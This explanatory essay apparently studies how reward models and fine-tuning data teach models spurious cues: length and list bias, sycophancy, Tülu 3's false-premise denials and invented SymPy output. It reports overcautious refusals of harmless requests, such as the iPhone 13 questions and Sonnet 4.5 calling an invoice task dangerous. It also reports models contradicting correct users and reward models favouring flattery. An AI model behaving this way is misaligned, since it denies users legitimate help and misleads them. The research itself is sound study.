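If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible. In the next stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

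Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in 70 of 100 pairs. A rule that always picks the longer answer is then right 70% of the time. A reward model that used only which answer was longer would fit the data best by giving the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points, because the formula then predicts a 70% chance of winning. But the language model gets that bonus for every longer answer, even on the kinds of question where people preferred the shorter one, so it can learn to write longer answers whatever the question.

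The 70% could arise because people like long answers, or because they like complete answers, which tend to be longer. The pairs alone may not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How much of the gain was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of length on small Llama models that are now long out of date. It used three sets of preference data: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD).

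| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the longer answer" is right | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| The reward model is right | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Average tokens per answer, before and after RLHF | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

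The fourth row comes from sorting answers into groups of similar length and measuring how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all of the overall gain came from longer answers.

The last row comes from a run that dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. AI judges, which may themselves favour length, rated the results about as highly as those from the learned reward. But length can't be the whole explanation, and training towards a target length must have changed something else as well. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%.

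Singhal and colleagues also balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. In the example above, this means discarding 40 of the 70 pairs in which the longer answer won. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, so it had learned little apart from length. On Stack, accuracy fell to 61.9%, but the language model trained with this reward wrote shorter answers than before RLHF, and the judges preferred them to answers from standard training 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing hardly weakened the link between length and reward. The researchers found that the reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and that their confident predictions tracked length even when wrong.

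### Lists, bold type and emoji

Layout can affect preferences in the same way. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained a feature such as bold type and removed only that feature, making 200 pairs for each feature. A judge indifferent to layout should choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the version with emoji 86.75% and the version with lists 75.75%. In larger collections of ordinary comparisons, people also favoured bold type and lists, though less strongly, but not emoji.

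A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with a list from a set of about 70,000 pairs, and the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time. When they added about 500 pairs that favoured lists, 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Training a language model with their reward models increased its already heavy use of bold type and lists.

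Some of these habits may begin before preference training. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared four models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no significant difference in how far their use of 24 features, including headers and lists, departed from human text. This evidence is weak because the average overuse rose in three of the four pairs, in one case from about 8 to 105 times the human rate.

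### Perhaps people want longer answers

But people may really want answers that are longer or better laid out. Singhal and colleagues concede that length can reflect how informative an answer is. LMSYS runs Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. Its article *Does style matter?* (2024) defends voters who care about how something is said as well as what is said. If people do want lists, then lists are part of what "helpful" means, and it is a mistake to call them a confound.

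One way to investigate is a length-controlled comparison, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this to a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares models' answers with those of a baseline model. They fitted the judge's choices with three terms:

P(win) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

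The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The length term grows with the difference in length but levels off for large differences, and the instruction term allows for some tasks being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero controls for length. Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length term is 1.0 and the instruction term is 0. The model then wins 65% of the actual comparisons, but would win an estimated 40% if the answers were equally long.

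Before this correction, GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Afterwards, the range was only 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). Arena's human votes weren't corrected for length, so this suggests the AI judge gave length more weight than people do.

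LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* applies the same approach to human votes and adds terms for layout and tone. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headers and 0.020 for lists. A very positive tone slightly raised a response's chance of winning a vote (0.029), while a neutral tone lowered it (−0.026).

Such a correction doesn't show whether the preference for length is reasonable. If a model's answers are longer because they include a warning that readers need, the length term may include the effect of the warning. Separating the two requires *counterfactual pairs*, which are two answers with the same content that differ in only one feature. If people prefer the version with the feature, they like the feature itself, but if only the reward model scores that version higher, the reward model has learned an artefact of the data.

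### Counterfactual pairs with human votes

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites keeps the effects of rewriting from counting for or against the feature. For each feature, they collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models.

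The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time. This was the largest bias in the study but also the closest to human preferences, since the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed on more than half. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. So the reply about what people want holds for lists in this study, but not for vague answers or needless jargon.

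The length test is narrower than it sounds. In one example, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long answer makes much the same points in inflated language, such as "muscular fortification", and mentions cortisol. Someone who dislikes that long answer may still want a longer answer that contains more information.

A matching overall rate can also hide disagreement. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but not always on the same pairs, and their choices differed from the majority's on 40.6% of the pairs.

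All four reward models had learned from the same preference data. When only one of the two answers in a pair used a list, that answer had won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it had won 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the models by training them further on pairs in which one of the features had been added to the losing answer. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The rise is unsurprising, because the feature appears only in the losing answers of the new pairs, which is itself a confound. A crossed design would also include pairs in which the better answer has the feature.

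### Finding features nobody thought of

All these tests begin with a list of suspects. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data supply the list. Their method has three steps:

1. They convert both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using about 4 of 32 features.
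2. A language model looks at pairs that score highly on a feature and describes it in words, and a second check discards inaccurate descriptions.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance of winning, with length held constant.

In votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), heavy formatting raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. The regression doesn't adjust for which model wrote the answer, so part of this effect may come from better models using more formatting. In Community Alignment, another of the seven datasets, a single model wrote all the candidate answers, so differences between models can't explain why using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the chance of winning by 48 points. Still, the researchers estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs. A reward model that favors lists for everyone has learned the majority's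 taste, and those annotators would not call its choices helpful.

In the same dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the questions had nothing to do with sustainability, so annotators were rejecting irrelevant answers. The preference could easily be misread as hostility to environmentalism, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. A reward model trained on these preferences could learn to mark down sustainability even where it is relevant.

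Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning an Arena vote by 31 points, the largest effect in the data, and voters often preferred toxic content to a refusal. To test whether a reward model learned this from the votes, the researchers swapped winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities didn't suffer. A model trained on the original votes to be "helpful" would have partly learned to comply with requests it should refuse.

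### Corrections that go too far, or move the problem

Developers have known for years that reward models can favor longer answers, but some newer models favor shorter ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on school mathematics. They paired a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477 words). An older model picked the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several leading models, whose makers had chosen training data to remove length bias, picked it less often when it was padded.

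The five models were also biased against expressions of uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. They were also biased towards agreeing with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that a model could otherwise judge correctly, the models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

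Telling judges to avoid sycophancy may not be enough to keep a reward model from favoring it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), an AI judge chose between answers using a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length:

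new reward = old reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times with λ at 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. In the control runs, with λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Confidence probably rose because hedging takes words and reward models already give lower scores to it. Shorter answers also leave less room for working things out, so overconfidence may not be what made the model less accurate.

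Developers tend to test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, which would miss this because the language model goes on to write new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can always distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend training a language model with the corrected reward and measuring the length, confidence and flattery of its answers as well as their accuracy.

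The test sets have confounds too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, for surface cues that predict the right answer. In the safety questions, a response with certain apologetic refusals was always the right one. A reward model could therefore do well on those questions by favouring apologies.

### Truthfulness and politics

Truthfulness seems less open to this problem, since the better answer is the true one. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an older family of open models, using four datasets: scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and obvious facts and falsehoods written by AI.

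They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. GPT-3.5 had written the pairs with instructions to keep style and length similar. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The model's lean to the left might come from learning the truth, or from political content in the training data. Fulay and colleagues tested the second explanation by searching for such content, and found it in about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others. They removed it before training, and the lean still appeared.

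The researchers next tested whether style could explain the lean. Suppose that "not" is more common in both the false statements and the right-leaning ones. A model that learned to score statements containing "not" lower would then seem to lean left without having learned anything about politics or truth. The researchers trained a very simple model that sees only runs of up to three words. If it showed the same lean, wording could explain the result. It did for the AI-written facts, so wording is the most likely explanation there. For the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relation to the larger models' scores.

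That rules out simple habits of wording, but not patterns that span a whole sentence. The models may also have learned associations in their original training, such as one between scientific language and one side's position on climate change. Fulay and colleagues do not identify the cause, and they acknowledge that their models may have learned artefacts of the datasets instead of truth.

"Left-leaning" is itself a loose description of what these models learned. When the overall lean is added to each topic's separate figure, right-leaning statements are ahead on 5 of the 15 topics listed, including the death penalty and taxation. The models leaned furthest left on labour unions.

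A control run that trains the same models on the same pairs with the labels reversed, so that false statements are preferred, could narrow down the cause of the left lean. If the lean also reversed, it would depend on what separates the true statements from the false ones, whether that is truth or wording. If the models still leaned left, the lean would come from the original model or the political statements, and it would be wrong to attribute it to training for truthfulness.

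## Tülu 3: question wording that switches on the wrong behaviour

A general-purpose chatbot has to learn many behaviours, such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests and correcting a user's mistakes. It also has to learn when each one is appropriate. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn a behaviour well and still attach it to the wrong cue. One model in the study answered a question about language with code when the question used words like "elucidate".

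Most companies keep their fine-tuning data secret, so outsiders who notice such a habit can't search the data for its cause. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did release the data for Tülu 3, along with the code and a copy of the model after each stage of training. Ai2 made Tülu 3 by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 in three sizes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. The second, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of better and worse answers. The last is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

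### Nineteen datasets, each with its own habits

The first stage used 939,344 prompts from 19 datasets. They include 107,276 coding prompts from Evol CodeAlpaca, 64,312 mathematics problems from NuminaMath, and 10,983 prompts from CoCoNot, which is used to teach the model when not to comply with a request.

Lambert and colleagues first looked for the best mixture of data for each skill, ignoring their tests of other skills. They then combined these mixtures and added or removed datasets to improve the skills that lagged. To check the result, they left out whole groups of data and compared benchmark scores. Without the safety data, for example, the small model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores stayed about the same. This check shows whether each dataset teaches its skill, but it won't reveal an accidental cue unless one of the benchmarks happens to contain it.

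Such cues arise because each dataset has its own wording and layout as well as its own purpose. A coding dataset contains only requests for code, so it has no examples of formally worded requests for anything else. Other datasets could supply those examples, but if they rarely use formal wording, it will predict code across the whole mix.

"Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of these uses are in the CodeAlpaca dataset, which supplies only about 11% of the prompts. The word is therefore roughly 44 times as common there as in the rest of the data. A model that treats "elucidate" as a sign that it should write code will usually be right during training.

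Murray and colleagues distinguish this from the usual examples of shortcut learning. In the stars-and-moons example from the first section, every picture had a correct label. Post-training data, by contrast, includes examples where the model should refuse or contradict the user, but few that show where that behaviour should stop.

### SURF: searching for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues built one tool to find these failures and another to trace them. The first, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. A researcher writes a description of the failure to look for, such as contradicting a user who is right. The program then repeats four steps:

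1. It picks up to five attributes from a large pool of short descriptions, such as "The query is in Russian". The pool came from Tülu 3's own training prompts.
2. A language model writes a prompt that fits all the chosen attributes. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
3. The model under test answers each prompt, and another model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure. A score above 70 means an unambiguous failure.
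4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and gives each attribute a weight, which is the total score of the kept prompts that have it. In the next round, attributes with more weight are more likely to be picked.

Suppose the program has kept three prompts, with scores of 90, 80 and 40. The first two use formal vocabulary and the third is about cooking. Formal vocabulary gets a weight of 170 (90 + 80) and cooking gets 40, so if these were the only attributes, the program would pick formal vocabulary 81% of the time.

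The scores usually settle within 5 to 15 rounds. Different runs settle on different kinds of prompt, so the researchers typically ran 15 in parallel.

### TURF: tracing a bad answer to the training data

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) starts from a single bad answer. Before it can run, a language model has to describe every training prompt and every training answer in ten short phrases each. The program sorts the phrases about prompts into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. It then traces the bad answer as follows:

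1. One model describes the answer in ten phrases without being told what is wrong with it. A second model, which does know, picks the three phrases most responsible for the failure.
2. For each of these, the program finds the 1,000 most similar phrases about training answers.
3. It looks up the prompts that went with those training answers and counts how often each group of prompt phrases occurs among them.
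4. It compares these counts for the features of the prompt that caused the failure. The feature with the highest count is the suspected cue.

In one case, a user asked the model to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code. The model gave a long answer with code. The feature "mentions a programming concept" had a count of 847 out of 1,000.

A high count shows only a rough correlation. TURF doesn't adjust for how common a feature is in the data as a whole, so a feature found in most prompts could get a high count alongside any kind of answer. TURF also only compares descriptions of texts, whereas the gradient-based methods described later try to estimate how much an example changed the model.

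### Formal words, company names and page layouts

For the code that followed formal language, TURF's count was 831 out of 1,000. The figures for "elucidate" make this more convincing because they compare the coding dataset with everything else. But Murray and colleagues don't report retraining the model without the formal coding prompts, so the evidence in this case is correlational.

Tülu 3 also sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models. Murray and colleagues found only 220 prompts about the model's identity in the data. TURF's count of 212 out of 1,000 is therefore low, but close to the highest possible. The errors about Claude are unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge, because Anthropic announced Claude in March 2023, nine months before Llama 3.1's knowledge ends.

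The training data may explain why so few prompts had this effect. Lambert and colleagues list only 24 different identity prompts, which they repeated to make 240. They also removed answers containing information about models or their developers from the other datasets, presumably to stop Tülu 3 from claiming to be someone else's model. This would also have removed examples in which the right answer to "Who made this model?" was another company.

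Two other cues lowered test scores. About 65% of the answers in the NuminaMath data use SymPy, a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it has to invent the tool's output. The cue for this behaviour appears to be LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas, which occurs in 23% of NuminaMath's prompts but only 0.07% of prompts in the other mathematics datasets.

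To test this, Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from another dataset without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented output was often wrong. The habit persisted through the final stage of training, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

The other cue came from prompts that ask the model to extract information from a text. These tend to have phrases such as "You will be shown" and headings such as "Context:", and they ask for an answer like "YES" or "No". Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logical reasoning questions into this layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and were often a single word. Its accuracy fell by 14% because leaving out the intermediate steps made it less likely to work out the answer.

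Both tests change the layout but keep the problem the same, so they show that the layout affects the trained model. They are weaker evidence about where the habit came from. The researchers also tried the extraction layout on Qwen2-7B, and its accuracy and answer length didn't change much, so the layout doesn't have this effect on every model. But Qwen2 differs from Tülu 3 in its original training as well as its fine-tuning, so Tülu 3 fine-tuned without the extraction data would have been a better comparison.

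Tülu 3 refuses many harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A keyword search of its training data found several examples that decline to give technical details of that phone. The examples were apparently meant to protect confidential information, but the model learned from them to refuse questions about the iPhone 13.

In other cases, the training answers themselves were bad. In one example, a parent wants to encourage a child to read, and the answer is a story called "Alex's Literary Adventure". Tülu 3 gives literary answers to simple questions like this about 8% of the time. The model learned what the examples showed, so no accidental cue is needed to explain this behaviour.

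### The lightning rod

Murray and colleagues' most thorough test is about inventions. CoCoNot, the dataset about when not to comply with a request, includes about 250 questions that credit an invention to the wrong person. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answer is that he did not invent it. These examples were meant to teach the model to reject false premises.

Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises in questions as well as false ones. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it.

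Two rules fit the 250 examples equally well because the premise is false in every one. One is to check whether the person made the invention and deny it if not. The other is to deny the premise of any question of the form "When did X invent Y?", which requires no knowledge of history.

Lambert and colleagues had a good reason to include CoCoNot. They report that contrastive prompts like those in the dataset helped stop their models from refusing safe requests. These prompts resemble ones the model should refuse, but it should answer them. The invention questions apparently weren't paired with similar questions that had true premises.

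To find out whether the 250 examples caused the false denials, Murray and colleagues fine-tuned models on different versions of the data. They independently varied the number of questions with false premises and the number with true premises and correct answers. Either removing questions with false premises or adding ones with true premises made the models less likely to deny true facts.

Another set of runs varied the number of false-premise questions, with and without the rest of CoCoNot. Models trained without the rest of CoCoNot denied true facts less often overall. So the habit had at least two sources, a general tendency to contradict the user and a specific response to invention questions. Looking only at the 250 questions would not have revealed the general tendency.

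The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims in all cases, so they kept the intended skill despite the balancing examples. If "all cases" includes the models trained on no invention questions, those 250 examples were hardly needed to teach that skill.

The false denials also depended on the question's position. They became less common when Murray and colleagues put other questions and answers before the test question. This happened even when the earlier answers were themselves denials, although correct answers reduced the false denials more. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to respond this way to an invention question that appears alone, as such questions do in the training data. A name like "the model that rejects false premises" would leave out both the form of the question and its position.

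### A phrase with no purpose

Murray and colleagues retrained models to test a second, harmless habit. Tülu 3 often ends a solution with "I hope it is correct" when a mathematics prompt has two numbered parts or sections labelled "Role A" and "Role B". More than 100,000 training examples fit this pattern, and the phrase appears in the answers to 93% of the prompts with numbered parts.

The researchers trained models on different amounts of this data, some with the phrase and some with it removed. Models that never saw the phrase in fine-tuning never used it, so it didn't come from Llama's original training. How often the other models used it depended on the balance between examples with and without it. The models had learned roughly how often to use the phrase after such prompts.

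Jiang, Sun and colleagues had already found the same habit by starting with the training data (*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues applied to preference data, to label each text with the concepts it contains. They then looked for pairs of concepts that occurred together unusually often but had little to do with each other. Since this method doesn't begin with a bad answer, it can suggest cues before anyone notices a problem.

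### What later training does to the cues

TURF searches only the data from the first stage of training, although the failures appeared in the finished model. The retraining experiments also left out full reinforcement learning. It is therefore unclear how much the later stages change what the model learned in the first.

Murray and colleagues compared Ai2's three copies of the small model. They measured how much shorter its answers became when a question was in Malay or Indonesian instead of English, and how often it left out introductions such as "Sure, here is the code" when a prompt contained the words "Write a Python function". Later training strengthened some habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The researchers found no way to predict which habits would strengthen and which would weaken. Models of all three sizes had learned the cues, and the smallest followed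 them most consistently.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* gives more evidence that later training can make unwanted behaviour worse. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on Dolci, the data for Ai2's later Olmo 3 models, and looked at four unwanted behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, such as flattering people who ask about speculative physics and inventing links when asked about sensitive subjects. All four became stronger during preference training. The model had learned something unintended from the preferred answers, as with the layout biases described in the previous section.

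*WildTrace* (2026) tests whether, after both later training stages, one can still detect which texts a model saw in supervised fine-tuning. The signs weaken but mostly remain. This fits what Murray and colleagues found, though it doesn't show that behaviours survive too.

### Frontier models in late 2025

Murray and colleagues also ran SURF on commercial models from late 2025, all of which newer models have since replaced. They searched for five behaviours in places where those behaviours didn't belong. Each search produced 75 prompts, and the table shows the percentage that brought out the failure.

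| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a correct user | Analysis that ignores the user's needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
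| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |

These figures come from prompts the program selected for causing failures, so they don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. A figure of 100 means the search succeeded every time, not that the model refuses every harmless request. But the failures didn't depend on one exact wording. The researchers reworded each of the top 45 prompts from each search 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version. Apart from unneeded mathematics, failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly.

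Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with an ordinary web programming task involving invoices and vouchers, and called the request dangerous. GPT-5.1 turned a list of plans for different kinds of weather into a Python program. When a user wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in a room, Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

The companies haven't published their training data, so outsiders can't use TURF to trace these failures. The failures resemble Tülu 3's, so they plausibly come from accidental cues too, but they could have other causes. They became much rarer when the researchers gave the Claude models the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them, which are long instructions about how to behave. Someone using an app with such a prompt would therefore have seen fewer of these failures than the table might suggest.

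### Whether developers can remove the cues

Murray and colleagues find their results reassuring, because faults with identifiable causes "can in principle be fixed". The experiments support this for faults that someone has already found. Balancing examples reduced the false denials about inventions, and removing "I hope it is correct" from the data removed it from the answers.

Finding the exact cue can be much harder, as Haiku 4.5's arithmetic shows. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues then asked whether 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. Haiku always answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Writing 2.0 instead of 2 left the failure rate at 100%, but writing 5.0 instead of 5 cut it to 5%. They saw no clear pattern. A developer could still add many correct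 sums in many wordings to the training data, but couldn't be sure which wordings were missing.

Listing every cue in advance isn't practical. TURF sorts the features of Tülu 3's prompts into 25,000 groups, which can form more than 312 million pairs, and any pair could be linked to any behaviour. Most of these links are harmless or even useful. For example, people who mention Python in a request usually want code. Someone has to decide which links are mistakes, and SURF can find only the kinds of failure that a researcher has thought to describe.

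Some cues are also hard to separate from other things in the data. Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to stop their model from learning the four unwanted behaviours, including filtering the data and changing the reward. The best method for each behaviour reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. Even after they filtered out examples of questionable fan fiction, preference training made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They suspect that the model still learned to do so from related examples elsewhere in the data.

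Removing data can have drawbacks too. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, mention that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills also made it less honest. Anthropic left that training out of the next version, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was markedly more honest when working as an agent, but somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the added vulnerability probably resulted from removing the training. The two versions differed in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the removal.

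For a known fault, adding balancing examples therefore seems a better first choice than deleting data, because it can preserve what the model was meant to learn. To find unknown faults, developers would do better to test each behaviour with many unrelated wordings than to try to list the cues. In the invention case, a few questions about real inventors would have exposed the problem before release.

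## Models trained on a stronger model's answers, and control runs with wrong labels

Developers often fine-tune a weaker model on answers written by a stronger one, a practice called distillation. In 2023, many people believed that distillation had allowed small open models to almost catch up with ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that their model had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

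Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal or better.

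However, the training lowered the larger LLaMA model's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The model mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before the training. GPT-4 judged 98% of the imitation's answers to be authoritative in tone, up from 57%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the imitation produced an overview, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong, which crowd workers without expertise could easily miss.

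Style may explain part of the lower factual score too. The researchers counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the expected one, and a model that has learned to give long, chatty answers may fail such a test even when it knows the fact. They also trained the same LLaMA model on about 6,000 short questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, and it scored 27. They conclude that imitation works much better for a narrow task than for all tasks at once. But 6,000 examples can't have covered many of the facts in the test, so some of that gain may have come from learning to answer briefly. A control run with the same questions and shuffled answers would have helped separate the two explanations.

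### A name picked up from style

A model can also pick up its teacher's name without seeing it in the fine-tuning data. Researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several well-known models and filtered out any that mentioned AI models or companies. They fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers and asked the fine-tuned models who they were.

After training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, the base version of Ai2's OLMo 3 32B claimed to be Claude 52.8% of the time. After training on GPT-4o's answers, it claimed to be a GPT model 70.5% of the time. A control model trained on human-written answers to the same questions claimed to be Claude only 2.8% of the time, so nearly all of the claims to be Claude came from training on Claude's answers. But the control model claimed to be GPT 45.5% of the time, up from 25.6% before any fine-tuning. Training on question-and-answer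 text of any kind therefore accounted for about 20 points of the rise in claims to be GPT, and GPT-4o's answers added another 25.

The proposed explanation is that the web text used to train recent models contains many chatbot answers, often with the chatbot's name nearby. The original model has already learned to associate Claude's prose style with the name, so training it to write in that style also makes it more likely to call itself Claude. Pythia, which was trained on text from before ChatGPT existed, didn't show the effect. Answers from the newer GPT-5.5 had little effect on OLMo, perhaps because its style is rarer in OLMo's original training text.

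To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English, with sentences such as "Brazil have many cities." This removed nearly all of the effect in two of three models. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its 66 points, so something in the substance of the answers mattered there. (Models can also pass on traits through data with no apparent connection to them, but here the style is a visible link.)

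A model may start calling itself Claude without adopting Claude's views. A large Qwen model trained on Claude's answers called itself Claude 40% of the time, but in all five samples it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China, while Claude's own answers hedged. Each of these results comes from a single training run and 22 identity questions, so small differences mean little. Still, if training on a thousand answers about everyday matters can make a model call itself Claude, that claim is weak evidence about how its makers trained it.

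### What reasoning traces changed

Later distillation transferred more than style. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long reasoning trace, including checks and abandoned attempts, before it answers. Qwen's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview, then a leading reasoning model. The test checks only the final answer, so confident prose couldn't have raised the score.

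The training text now contained the working as well as the answer, and the tests covered the same kinds of problem as the training. Qwen was also a far stronger starting point than LLaMA. When Li and colleagues let the original models try each problem 2 to 16 times and used the answer key to pick the best attempt, those models did about as well as the fine-tuned ones did with one attempt. Llama 3.1 8B seldom solved the problems even in eight attempts, and it gained little from the traces. The traces therefore seem mainly to have made models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed (from 74.1 to 73.0), which fits the 2023 finding that imitation adds little knowledge.

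### Wrong answers, random digits and shuffled steps

Li and colleagues ran controls to find out which part of the traces mattered. They took 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and damaged them in different ways. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original Qwen) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
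| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Correct traces, 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Correct traces, all digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Correct traces, words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| Correct traces, all steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Correct traces, all steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

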